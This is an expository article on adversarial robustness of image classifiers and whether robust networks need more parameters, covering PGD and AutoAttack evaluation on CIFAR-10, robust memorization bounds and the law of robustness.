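# Adversarial robustness and network size: why robust classifiers need more capacity

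## What a robust classifier is and how its size is measured

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the correct label after someone deliberately makes a small change to its input. Most research on it concerns neural networks that classify images. These networks are accurate on ordinary images but very easy to fool. RobustBench, the field's public leaderboard, lists an ordinarily trained network that classifies 94.78% of its test images correctly, but 0.0% once an attacker may adjust the pixels slightly. An input altered to cause a mistake is called an adversarial example. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) mentions that adversarial examples also affect spam filters, malware detectors, question answering and voice recognition.

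Some training methods repair much of this damage, but the networks that resist attack best tend to be large. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) concluded in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that a network needs much more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify unaltered inputs. Whether they are right depends a good deal on how we define robustness and size.

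### The attacker's limits

CIFAR-10, the dataset behind much of the evidence, holds 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images from ten classes such as airplane, frog and truck. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value per pixel, so it consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. Under the usual rules, the attacker knows everything about the network and may change all 3,072 numbers in an image, each by at most 8. A red value of 120, for example, can become anything from 112 to 128. Researchers usually rescale the values to lie between 0 and 1, so they write this limit as 8/255, about 3% of the range.

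The 8/255 is the perturbation radius, ε, and it depends on a norm, which is a rule for measuring the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance. Moving all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 but an ℓ2 change of about 1.74, more than three times the radius of 0.5 in the standard ℓ2 test on CIFAR-10. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) averaged the leaderboard's scores and got 53.44% for the 98 networks in the ℓ∞ test and 76.36% for the 20 in the ℓ2 test. A robustness score therefore means little unless its norm and radius are given.

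The rules assume that a horse still looks like a horse after such a small change. This is usually true, but *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the original label no longer fits roughly 10% of attacked images. The estimate comes from a small study in which people looked at the attacked images that fooled the paper's best network. In one example, people no longer agreed that a horse was a horse. A sensible classifier should therefore probably not reach a perfect score at 8/255.

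### Training against the attacker

Ordinary training adjusts the parameters θ (the numbers inside the network) to lower a loss L, which measures how wrong the output is for an image x with label y. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst version of each image that the attacker's limits allow. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

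The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. δ is the attacker's change, a list of 3,072 small numbers. The attack finds the maximum over every δ within the radius. E is the average over images, in practice the training images. Training finds the minimum over the network's parameters.

For a large network the exact maximum is out of reach. The usual substitute is projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts at a random point within the radius and repeats this step:

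$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

Suppose the step size α is 2/255, and earlier steps have raised the horse's red value from 120 to 127. The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the loss rises for each of the 3,072 values. If it is positive for this one, the value goes up by 2, to 129. That exceeds the limit of 8 from the original, so the projection Π brings it back to 128. The attack updates the other 3,071 values in the same way at the same time. It uses only the sign of the gradient, because each value has its own allowance and the attacker gains most by using all of them in full. After ten or so steps, the training program updates the parameters on the attacked horse as if it were an ordinary training image. The next time the horse comes up, the program creates a new attack against the updated network. According to Bartoldson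 and colleagues, a training iteration with ten PGD steps takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

To test whether PGD gets close enough to the true maximum, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were nearly the same every time, and they conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better. This has held up fairly well for their own network, but not for many other defences.

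### Why weak attacks overstate robustness

When an attack fails on an image, there may be no adversarial example within the radius, or the attack may have missed one. Robust accuracy measured with an attack is therefore an upper limit on the true value. Mądry and colleagues report that their CIFAR-10 network has 56.1% accuracy against a single gradient step, 50.0% against seven PGD steps and 45.8% against twenty.

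Other failures are much worse. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blame them on two features of ordinary PGD, its fixed step size and its use of the cross-entropy loss. With cross-entropy, multiplying all of a network's output scores by 1,000 leaves every label the same but brings the probability of the chosen class so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. PGD then has no direction to move in, and the network looks robust. When Croce and Hein divided the scores of one published defence with this problem by a constant, PGD changed many more of its labels.

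Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with cross-entropy and one with a loss that doesn't change when the network's outputs are rescaled. FAB searches for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between classes, and Square Attack tries random changes without using gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Across 49 published networks (excluding those with random components), AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one, and the drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them. One network had 89.48% accuracy under the cross-entropy version of PGD and 0.00% under AutoAttack. The network of Mądry and colleagues had 44.04% under AutoAttack.

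AutoAttack can also overstate robustness. RobustBench treats it as complementary to attacks designed for a particular defence, and one such attack cut a leading entry's robust accuracy from 75.28% to 73.10%. A two-point difference between a small and a large network may therefore come from the attack rather than their size.

### Two gaps

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after the attack. The gap between clean and robust accuracy is easy to confuse with the gap between robust accuracy on training images and on test images. Schmidt and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with PGD and got about 87% clean accuracy and 47% robust accuracy on test images, a gap of about 40 points. Robust accuracy on the training images was about 50 points higher than on the test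 images, so roughly 97%.

The robustness gap is a network's clean accuracy minus its robust accuracy, here 87 − 47 = 40 points. The robust generalization gap is its robust accuracy on training data minus its robust accuracy on test data, here about 50 points. The 97% robust accuracy on training data is evidence that the 40-point gap was not due to a lack of capacity, because a network that was too small to resist the attack would also have had low robust accuracy on the training images.

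Both gaps also depend on when training stops. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images peaked at 56.8% and then dropped to 48.6%, while the robust loss on the training images kept falling. They named this robust overfitting. Clean accuracy barely moved, from 86.1% to 86.6%, so the robustness gap grew from about 29 to 38 points with no change in the network's size. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) show that robust overfitting is mild at a radius of 2/255 and gets worse towards 8/255.

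Training a network for robustness also lowers its clean accuracy, and this loss is different from both gaps. Bunzel estimates that the loss averages 7.59 points for the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ networks, compared with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar architecture. The same robust networks have an average robustness gap of 34 points.

### Size, compute and capacity

Network size here means the number of parameters. Depth is the number of layers. Width is the number of units in a layer, or the number of channels in image networks. Each channel is the grid of outputs from one small filter that slides across the image.

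Most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers are wide residual networks, which Zagoruyko and Komodakis introduced in *Wide Residual Networks* (2016). A residual network adds the output of each block of layers to the block's input, which makes deep networks easier to train. WideResNet-28-10 has 28 layers and a width multiplier of 10. The multiplier increases the number of channels in the network's three groups of blocks from 16, 32 and 64 to 160, 320 and 640. The network has 36.5 million parameters in total.

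Doubling a network's width roughly quadruples its number of parameters, because every channel in one layer connects to every channel in the next. Doubling the depth only roughly doubles the number. Zagoruyko and Komodakis count 2.2, 8.9 and 35.7 million parameters for 40-layer networks with width multipliers of 2, 4 and 8. In Bartoldson and colleagues' figures, going from 40 to 82 layers at a multiplier of 4 raises the count from 9 to 20 million.

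FLOPs, or floating-point operations, measure the arithmetic that a network performs, and they are not proportional to the parameter count. In WideResNet-28-10, a typical layer in the first group has 9 × 160 × 160 = 230,400 weights and applies them at 1,024 positions in the image. A typical layer in the last group has sixteen times as many weights but applies them at only 64 positions, so each layer performs about 236 million multiplications. Removing a layer from the last group therefore saves much more memory for weights than removing one from the first, but about the same amount of computation.

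Capacity is the range of functions a network can represent. It grows with the network's size but also depends on how the parameters are arranged. *GRAPE* (2026), a paper on a method of the same name for training compact robust networks, cites earlier experiments in which a smaller last stage sometimes made a network more robust.

Theorems about size mostly rely on two more precise quantities. One is the Lipschitz constant of a function, which is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. For f(x) = 3x it is 3, and for a function that climbs from −1 to +1 over a distance of 0.1 it is at least 20. A two-class classifier can choose its label by the sign of a score. If the score for an input is 2 and the score function's Lipschitz constant is 10, no change to the input smaller than 0.2 can flip the label. The law of robustness, a theorem about how many parameters a network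 needs to fit noisy data smoothly, is stated in terms of this constant.

The VC dimension is the largest number of points that a class of models can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane can split the three corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but they can't split any four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. For the usual kinds of network, the numbers of parameters and layers limit the VC dimension. Proving that robust classification requires a high VC dimension therefore also proves that it requires a large network.

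### Points and boxes

Mądry and colleagues use a picture to explain why robustness would need extra capacity. Each point sits in a box that contains everything an ℓ∞ attacker can turn it into. A simple line may separate two sets of points and still cut through their boxes.

For example, the horizontal line at height 0.5 separates blue points at (0, 0) and (4, 0) from a red point at (2, 1). If an attacker can move each coordinate by up to 0.8, each point becomes a box of possible positions. The blue boxes reach up to height 0.8 and the red box between them reaches down to 0.2, so no straight line can separate the colours, although the boxes do not touch. A V-shaped boundary that dips under the red box, such as y = 2|x − 2| − 1.5, can separate them. A network needs two hidden units to represent this V, but none to represent the straight line.

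The picture makes the idea plausible, but it only compares a bent boundary with a straight one. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network draws boundaries that are very far from straight, so it may well already have enough capacity for the boxes. The picture also doesn't show how much capacity 50,000 boxes in 3,072 dimensions would take.

### Three claims in one phrase

"Robustness requires larger networks" can mean at least three things:

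1. No small network is robust on the task in question (the impossibility claim).
2. Small robust networks exist, but training does not find them (the training claim).
3. Larger networks merely do better (the trend claim).

Only a proof can establish that no small network is robust on a task at a given radius, because a failed search may have missed one that exists. The proof must also cover the relevant data, since a theorem about the worst possible dataset may not apply to CIFAR-10. A single small network that is robust on the task refutes the claim for that task and radius.

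Failed training runs don't distinguish the impossibility claim from the training claim. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks ended up giving every image the same label, which is consistent with both claims. Pruning, which means training a large robust network and then removing parts of it, provides better evidence. If the remaining small network is more robust than one of the same shape trained from scratch, the obstacle was in the training, and someone with a small device but access to a large computer can work around it. *GRAPE* instead adds capacity to a small network during adversarial training to see whether this leads to a different and more compact solution.

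The trend claim is the weakest of the three and the easiest to support. RobustBench lists three networks from one 2021 paper, each trained with 100 million additional synthetic images. The smallest, a PreActResNet-18, has 58.50% robust accuracy, WideResNet-28-10 has 63.38% and WideResNet-70-16 has 66.10%. Size clearly helps here, but these results show no minimum below which robustness disappears. The PreActResNet-18 is also more robust than the much larger WideResNet-34-10 from Mądry and colleagues, which has 44.04% robust accuracy, so data and training method can outweigh size. Comparing networks by size also requires equal training. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) reports experiments on handwritten digits in which narrow networks took up to seven passes through the data to fit it and the widest took two. Stability rose with width across the whole range only when every network had trained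 for seven passes.

"Robust" can also refer to either the training images or new ones, and this ambiguity affects all three claims. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 that fit the CIFAR-10 training set robustly after 3,000 passes but still do badly on test images. The paper concludes that capacity "is not the current bottleneck" for the amount of data available, although larger networks would help if the training set grew by a few orders of magnitude.

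## Proofs about fitting the training data robustly

The simplest proofs about how large a robust network must be concern the training data alone. They concern how many parameters a ReLU network needs for memorization and for robust memorization. In a ReLU network, each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum, or zero if the sum is negative. Memorization means giving the correct label to any N points in d dimensions, and robust memorization means giving the correct label everywhere within a set distance of each point. The theorems are about whether a suitable network exists, not whether training would find it.

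### Memorizing the points alone

Ordinary memorization of N points takes about √N parameters. Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir (2025), in *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization*, describe how this number fell. Early constructions used about N parameters, Park and colleagues reached N^(2/3) in 2021, and Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir reached √N the same year with a very deep network only 12 units wide. At least about √N parameters are necessary, because a class of networks that can label any N points in every possible way has a VC dimension of at least N, and the VC dimension of ReLU networks with P parameters is at most about P².

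For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, √N is about 224. A network with 224 parameters could store 50,000 labels only if each parameter were extremely precise. Even with two classes, the labels carry 50,000 bits, or about 223 bits per parameter, while the parameters of real networks usually have 32 or fewer. Most bounds in this area also leave out constant and logarithmic factors, so they are more useful for showing how the required size grows than for predicting the size of an actual network.

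### Replacing points with balls

Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019) proved in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* that fitting training data robustly requires more capacity than fitting it without robustness. Their result applies to any class of networks that can robustly fit every set of N points in d dimensions, with any plus and minus labels, provided the points are more than 2δ apart. A network fits the points robustly if it gives the correct label everywhere within δ of each one. The VC dimension of such a class is at least of order Nd. Without the robustness condition, a VC dimension of order N log N is enough.

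The proof hides many extra points inside the protected balls:

1. Place N/2 tiny clusters far apart. Each cluster has d points, one a short step from the cluster's centre along each coordinate axis. This makes Nd/2 points in total.
2. Label these points plus or minus in any way. In each cluster with both labels, there is a flat surface through the centre with all the plus points on one side and all the minus points on the other.
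3. Put a ball of radius δ on each side, almost touching the surface. A large ball looks nearly flat from close up, so if the cluster is small enough, one ball covers all its plus points and the other covers all its minus points.
4. There are now N balls. By assumption, some network in the class outputs plus throughout every plus ball and minus throughout every minus ball. This network labels all Nd/2 points correctly.

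The labels in step 2 were arbitrary, so the class can label Nd/2 points in every possible way, and its VC dimension is at least Nd/2. Ordinary memorization doesn't guarantee this bound, because it fixes the label only at the centre of each ball.

*Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022), which also proves an exponential bound for new data, turns this into a parameter count. If the VC dimension is at least of order Nd and at most about P², then the number of parameters P is at least about √(Nd). Robustness would multiply the minimum size by √d, which is about 55 for CIFAR-10.

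The factor of √d probably understates how many more parameters robustness requires in networks of realistic depth. The VC dimension grows roughly with the number of parameters P times the number of layers, so it approaches P² only in extremely deep networks. With a fixed number of layers, the same argument gives about N parameters for ordinary memorization and about Nd for robust memorization, up to logarithms, so the factor is d rather than √d.

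Li and colleagues also describe a network that fits the training data robustly with about Nd parameters. For each plus point, a small subnetwork measures how far the input is from that point. It outputs more than 3/4 within the protected radius and less than 1/(2N) near any minus point. The network adds up these outputs. Near a plus point the sum is above 3/4, and near a minus point it is below 1/2, because it has at most N terms that are each below 1/(2N). A threshold between 1/2 and 3/4 therefore gives the label. Each subnetwork needs about d parameters, mainly to store the d coordinates of its point.

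The required network size seems to lie between √(Nd) and Nd, but the two bounds don't cover the same radii. The construction that gives the upper bound works only if the protected radius is less than half of the largest possible one. The lower bound comes from the hardest case, where the balls almost touch.

### How the cost grows with the radius

*The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) gives bounds for every radius in terms of the robustness ratio ρ, which is the protected radius divided by half the smallest distance between two differently labelled points. The task is ordinary memorization at ρ = 0, while at ρ = 1 the protected balls around the closest two differently labelled points touch, so no continuous function can fit both. Only the ratio matters, because doubling all distances in the data and halving the weights in the first layer leaves the network's outputs unchanged.

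A three-dimensional example illustrates their version of the VC argument. Suppose the points (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) should be labelled plus, minus and plus. Take (1, −1, 1) as a plus training point and (−1, 1, −1) as a minus training point. These are 2√3 apart, so the largest possible radius is √3, or about 1.73. Each of the three original points is √2, or about 1.41, from the training point with its own label. Balls with ρ = 1.41/1.73, or about 0.82, therefore just reach all three. The same construction works for the other seven labellings, so an architecture that can robustly memorize any two training points at this ratio can label the three original points in every way.

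With k points instead of three, the balls must have a ratio of √(1 − 1/k). Repeating the construction for N/2 pairs of training points gives a lower bound of about √(N/(1 − ρ²)) parameters. This bound is only 15% more than √N at ρ = 0.5 and 2.3 times √N at ρ = 0.9. It reaches √(Nd) at ρ = √(1 − 1/d), which is 0.9998 for CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues' bound is therefore correct, but the proof covers only balls that are almost as large as possible.

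### Why the first layer must be wide

At moderate ratios, Kim and colleagues get a much stronger bound from the width of the first hidden layer. A single hidden unit can memorize a dataset with a red point at the origin and d blue points, each one unit along a different axis. The unit adds up the coordinates, which gives 0 at the origin and 1 at every blue point, so a threshold at 1/2 separates the two colors.

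The surface where the coordinates add up to 1/2 is only 1/(2√d) from the origin. In 3,072 dimensions this distance is 0.009, although the nearest blue point is at distance 1. An attacker can cross the surface by raising every coordinate slightly, because the small changes add up. The single unit is therefore robust only up to ρ = 1/√d, or about 0.018.

Adding units to the first layer helps, but slowly. A first layer with m units turns the d input numbers into m weighted sums, so the input can change in at least d − m independent directions without changing any of the sums. If a point in the red ball and a point in a blue ball differ only by such a change, the network must give both the same label, which is wrong for one of them.

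The balls have radius ρ/2, so this happens whenever the space of undetectable changes comes within ρ of a blue point. The squared distances from the d blue points to a space of dimension d − m average m/d, so at least one blue point is within √(m/d) of it. To avoid the collision, ρ can be at most √(m/d), so m must be at least ρ²d. In three dimensions, for example, a single unit fails for any ρ above √(1/3), or about 0.58.

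For general N, the first layer needs at least ρ²·min(N − 1, d) units. Adding layers doesn't reduce this minimum, because later layers receive only the sums that the first layer computes. Each unit has d incoming weights, so when N is larger than d, the first layer alone has at least ρ²d² parameters. Combining this with the VC argument gives a lower bound of about ρ²d² + d + √(N/(1 − ρ²)) parameters, with the last term capped at √(Nd).

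Egosi and colleagues had already proved that a width of order log N is enough when the radius ρ is below roughly 1/√d. They also proved that if ρ stays fixed, the width must grow at least as fast as log N, however deep the network is. This rules out robust versions of the 12-unit-wide construction for large datasets. But the constants in this lower bound are weak, and for N = 50,000 and ρ = 0.3 it requires a width of only three units.

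### How few parameters are enough

In the other direction, Kim and colleagues construct networks for three ranges of ρ, measured in ℓ2. Each construction starts by randomly projecting the data from d dimensions to m. The projection multiplies distances between points by about √(m/d) but doesn't change the radius of the balls, so the balls stay apart as long as ρ is at most about 0.4·√(m/d).

**Up to ρ = 1/(5N√d), about √N parameters are enough.** The network projects the data to about log N dimensions and divides this space into a grid of cells. The balls are so small that some shift of the grid puts each ball entirely inside one cell, and no cell contains balls with different labels. The network then converts each cell to a whole number and memorizes the numbers with the √N construction of Vardi and colleagues. Robustness requires no extra parameters here, apart from logarithmic factors.

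**For ρ from there up to 1/(5√d), about N·d^(1/4)·√ρ parameters are enough if a small error is acceptable.** This count rises from √N to N as ρ grows. Some balls now cross the borders between cells, so the network memorizes the points in groups and shifts the grid for each group. Because a ReLU network is continuous, it can't jump from one cell's number to the next, and it gives wrong outputs in thin bands along the borders. Kim and colleagues can make these bands so thin that a random point in a ball will almost never land in one. But an attacker doesn't pick points at random, so this is not robustness in the usual sense. Adding units that switch abruptly between two values removes the error.

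When ρ is above 1/(5√d), about Nd²ρ⁴ parameters are enough to fit the data robustly with no error. The balls are too large for log N dimensions, so the number of dimensions m has to grow in proportion to ρ²d. The network has about N layers of width m, each with about (ρ²d)² weights. As ρ grows, the total rises from about N to about Nd².

Earlier constructions needed about N parameters for ρ below 1/√d (Egosi and colleagues) and about Nd² for any ρ (Yu, Gao and Zhang in 2024). When N is larger than d, the width of the new networks matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors, so the required width is more or less settled in ℓ2. The required number of parameters is still open, because the lower bound requires one wide layer while the construction uses about N of them, and nobody has shown which is closer to the number needed.

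### The numbers for CIFAR-10

Applying these bounds requires knowing how far apart the classes are. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured this for four image datasets. On CIFAR-10, the two closest training images with different labels are 0.212 apart in ℓ∞, or about 54 of the 255 brightness levels. Dividing the standard radius of 8/255 (0.031) by half this distance (0.106) gives a ρ of about 0.3.

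With N = 50,000 and d = 3,072, the bounds come to the following, ignoring hidden constants and logarithms:

| Bound | Formula | CIFAR-10 | Where it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary memorization | √N | 224 | No attacker |
| Lower bound, Li and colleagues | √(Nd) | 12,400 | ℓ2, ρ of at least 0.9998 |
| Lower bound from width, Kim and colleagues | ρ²d² | 850,000 at ρ = 0.3 | ℓ2 and ℓ∞, any ρ |
| Upper bound, Li and colleagues (nonzero weights only) | Nd | 154 million | ℓ2 and ℓ∞, ρ below 0.5 |
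| Upper bound, Kim and colleagues | Nd²ρ⁴ | 3.8 billion at ρ = 0.3 | ℓ2, ρ above 0.0036 |
| Upper bound, Yu and colleagues | Nd² | 472 billion | ℓ2, any ρ |

Yang and colleagues measured distances only in ℓ∞, so their figures don't give a value of ρ for the ℓ2 test. The VC argument also fails in ℓ∞, where the balls are boxes and a single coordinate always separates two boxes that don't overlap. One coordinate can split off only one point of a cluster, so the boxes can't produce every labelling. Kim and colleagues prove their version for every ℓp norm except ℓ∞. Li and colleagues state theirs for ℓ∞ as well, but it relies on the theorem of Gao and colleagues, whose proof uses round balls.

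In ℓ∞, the constructions of Kim and colleagues also work over a much smaller range of ρ, because they enclose each box in a round ball, and the corners of a box are √d times farther from its centre than its sides are. They work only up to ρ = 1/√d, or 0.018 for CIFAR-10, far below 0.3. The range in which robustness needs no extra capacity shrinks to 1/(5Nd). At that limit, an attacker on CIFAR-10 may change each pixel value by less than a ten-millionth of one brightness level.

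Two results apply to CIFAR-10's usual ℓ∞ test. The width bound requires about 276 units in the first layer, which means about 850,000 weights. Unlike the other bounds, it has no hidden constant. Li and colleagues' construction needs about 154 million nonzero weights. It extends to ten classes if the network sums the outputs for each class separately.

These two numbers count different things, so the true minimum need not lie between them. The 850,000 includes weights that are zero. If only nonzero weights count, the width bound no longer limits the number of parameters, and the best lower bound in ℓ∞ is again about √N. In ℓ2 at ρ = 0.3, counting every weight leaves a gap from 850,000 to 3.8 billion, a factor of about 4,500.

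### What the bounds imply for real classifiers

The lower bounds are for the worst possible dataset, which CIFAR-10 is not. The width bound comes from an artificial arrangement of points along the axes, and the VC argument requires a network for every possible labelling, including random ones. CIFAR-10's photographs have a lot of structure that a network can exploit, so a much smaller network may well fit them robustly. The upper bounds hold for every dataset, including CIFAR-10, so the theorems are better evidence that a robust network of a certain size exists than that a smaller one does not.

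The ratio is also fragile, because it depends on the closest pair of images in the whole dataset. In SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits, Yang and colleagues found a duplicated image with two different labels. No classifier can memorize that pair, even without an attacker. After they removed three of the 73,257 training images, the smallest distance was 0.094, which makes ρ about 0.66. For ratios above 1/2 in ℓ∞, Kim and colleagues show that the first layer needs the full min(N − 1, d) units, or 3,072 for SVHN. (Yu and colleagues had proved a similar bound for ratios of at least 0.8.) Removing three images thus changes the result from impossible to a requirement of 3,072 units, and removing a few more might lower that requirement. This is evidence against the idea that the bound measures how difficult the task really is.

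Part of the argument also does not apply to convolutional networks. The theorems count every connection in a fully connected network as a separate parameter. A convolutional layer with 16 filters of 3 by 3 pixels produces 16,384 outputs for a CIFAR-10 image from 432 weights, because it reuses each filter at every position. Such a layer can therefore have far more than 276 outputs without needing close to 850,000 parameters.

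Even taken at face value, the lower bounds are too small to explain what happens in practice. WideResNet-28-10 has 36.5 million parameters, about 43 times as many as the width bound requires, so if it is too small to be robust on CIFAR-10, it must be for a reason other than these bounds.

One likely reason is that real classifiers have to work on new images. A program that stores all 50,000 training images and gives each input the label of the nearest one robustly memorizes the training set at any ratio below 1. It stores Nd numbers, the same 154 million as the construction of Li and colleagues, which is also little more than a copy of the training images. The program has perfect robust accuracy on the training data, but these theorems don't imply that it would classify new images correctly.

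## Proofs about fitting noisy data with a smooth function

The law of robustness is about typical random data, whereas the memorization bounds are about the worst possible dataset. According to this law, a function can fit noisy labels smoothly only if it has about nd parameters, where n is the number of training points (N in the memorization bounds) and d is the number of input dimensions. This section also uses p for the number of parameters and L for the Lipschitz constant, the most a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. If a training point's score is +1 or −1, its sign therefore stays the same under any input change smaller than 1/L.

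### One hidden unit per training point

Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, proposed the first version of the law. It concerns networks with one hidden layer of k units. The n training points are spread uniformly over the unit sphere in d dimensions, and each has a random label of +1 or −1, like a coin flip. They conjectured that, with high probability, every such network that fits all the labels has

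$$L \ge c\,\sqrt{n/k}$$

where c is a fixed constant. Fitting the labels takes only about n/d units, and the bound is then about √d. With as many dimensions as a CIFAR-10 image has, this shrinks the guaranteed distance 1/L to about 0.018, although the training points are more than 1 apart. To bring L down to a constant, the network needs about n units, or one per training point.

One unit per point is also enough. In high dimensions, two random points on the sphere are almost perpendicular, so their dot product is close to 0, while the dot product of a point with itself is 1. The unit 10·ReLU(xᵢ·x − 0.9) therefore outputs 1 at training point xᵢ and 0 at all the others. The sum of these units, each multiplied by its point's label, is a network that fits every label with L = 10. If the conjecture is right, no network with far fewer units can fit the labels with a similar L.

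Bubeck and colleagues also trained networks on data of this kind and used the largest gradient at randomly drawn points as a stand-in for L. As d grew, this gradient stayed roughly constant with k = n but rose roughly in proportion to √d with k = 10n/d. They proved the conjecture only in special cases, such as when n is about as large as d. *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks* (2021) then proved it for networks with bounded weights.

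### The law for almost any network

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a much more general version. The labels need only be partly random, and the noise level σ² is the average variance of the label given the input.

Suppose the labels are +1 or −1 and someone has flipped 10% of them at random. For an image that should be +1, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average label, 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The mean squared error of such predictions, σ², is 0.36. A function can get well below 0.36 on a large training set only by learning which labels were flipped.

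The theorem covers every function whose mean squared training error is at least γ below the noise level. With high probability, all of them have

$$L \ge \frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

up to constant and logarithmic factors. A network with one hidden layer of k units has about kd parameters, which turns √(nd/p) into the √(n/k) of the original conjecture. When p is about n, L must be of order √d. For L to stay constant, p must be of order nd. This matches the VC bound of Gao and colleagues, but for typical data.

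The theorem counts a reused weight only once, so unlike the width bound of Kim and colleagues, it also applies to convolutional networks. Depth barely affects the bound if the product of the layers' norms doesn't grow exponentially. The general bound for a network with D layers is √(nd/(Dp)), which seems to favour using parameters for depth rather than width, but Bubeck and Sellke knew of no network that gains from the difference.

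### Why a smooth function rarely fits random labels

The proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions that makes any smooth function of a random point almost constant. For example, the first coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere is a function with L = 1, and it can be anything from −1 to 1. But the squares of all the coordinates add up to 1, so in 3,072 dimensions the typical size of each is only 0.018.

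Isoperimetry extends this to every smooth function f:

$$P\big(|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f|\ge t\big)\le 2\exp\left(-\frac{dt^2}{2cL^2}\right)$$

Here c is a constant that depends on the distribution. With c = 1, L = 1 and d = 3,072, the chance that f(x) differs from its average by 0.1 or more is less than one in two million. Gaussian distributions and uniform distributions on spheres and cubes all satisfy isoperimetry. The theorem also allows mixtures of such distributions, so each class of images could form its own cluster.

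The proof is simplest for coin-flip labels and a finite list of M functions:

1. Pick one function from the list before seeing the data. To fit the labels, it must output +1 at about half of the training points and −1 at the other half.
2. Its average output can't be close to both. If the average is 0 or less, an output of +1 is at least 1 above it, and isoperimetry limits the probability of this at a random point to about exp(−d/L²). If the average is above 0, the same limit applies to an output of −1.
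3. About n/2 independent points need the rare output. Their probabilities multiply, so the function fits all the labels with probability at most about exp(−nd/L²), leaving out constants.
4. The probability that at least one of the M functions fits is at most the sum of their probabilities, M·exp(−nd/L²) = exp(log M − nd/L²). This is tiny unless log M is at least about nd/L². A function that fits therefore probably exists only if L is at least about √(nd/log M).

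The number of parameters enters through log M. If each parameter is a 32-bit number, an architecture with p parameters can represent at most 2^(32p) functions, so log M is at most about 22p. If the parameters vary continuously, Bubeck and Sellke lay a grid over the possible values, fine enough that every network is close to one on the grid. This works if a small change in the parameters changes the function only slightly. The parameters must also be bounded, or the grid would have infinitely many points.

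When labels are partly random, the function doesn't have to fit them exactly. Bubeck and Sellke show that if its training error is γ below the noise level, its outputs must correlate with the noise. Specifically, the average of f(xᵢ)·zᵢ must be at least γ/4, where zᵢ is the noise in label i. A nearly constant function can't meet this bound, because the noise averages out to about zero. The rest of the proof is much the same.

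### How close the bound is to the true minimum

About nd parameters are enough, for much the same reason as in Li and colleagues' construction. If the training points are at least 1 apart, we can place a bump on each one that falls from the height of its label to 0 over a distance of 1/2. The bumps don't overlap, and none is steeper than 2. Storing the points and their labels takes n(d + 1) numbers.

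Bubeck and Sellke use fewer parameters by first projecting the data to p/n dimensions. This reduces the distances between points by a factor of about √(nd/p), so the bumps must be narrower and steeper by the same factor. The resulting steepness matches the lower bound, up to logarithmic factors, for every p from about n to nd.

For CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million. WideResNet-28-10 has about a quarter that many parameters, so √(nd/p) is only about 2. Even if CIFAR-10 images filled all 3,072 dimensions, the law would hardly prevent a network of this size from fitting them smoothly.

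### The numbers for MNIST and ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with the experiments of Mądry and colleagues on MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. In those experiments, robust test accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% when the networks reached roughly 200,000 parameters, and it was about 95% at 3 million.

Each image has 784 pixels, so multiplying n by d gives 47 million parameters, far more than the networks needed. But most combinations of 784 pixel values look nothing like a digit, so the images probably lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions. Two earlier estimates put this effective dimension slightly above 10. Bubeck and Sellke use a range of 15 to 150, which gives a predicted 10⁶ to 10⁷ parameters, compared with an observed range of 2×10⁵ to 3×10⁶. The classical rule of one parameter per data point gives only 60,000.

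They call the comparison "highly speculative", for several reasons:

- Estimates of the effective dimension are uncertain, and the scale of the data matters too. A sphere of radius r behaves as if it had d/r² dimensions.
- It is unclear what the noise level of MNIST is. Bubeck and Sellke tentatively use the couple of percent of digits that good ordinary networks get wrong.
- The theorem measures changes in ℓ2, while the experiments used ℓ∞.
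- The theorem is about training error and L, while the experiments measured robust accuracy on new images.

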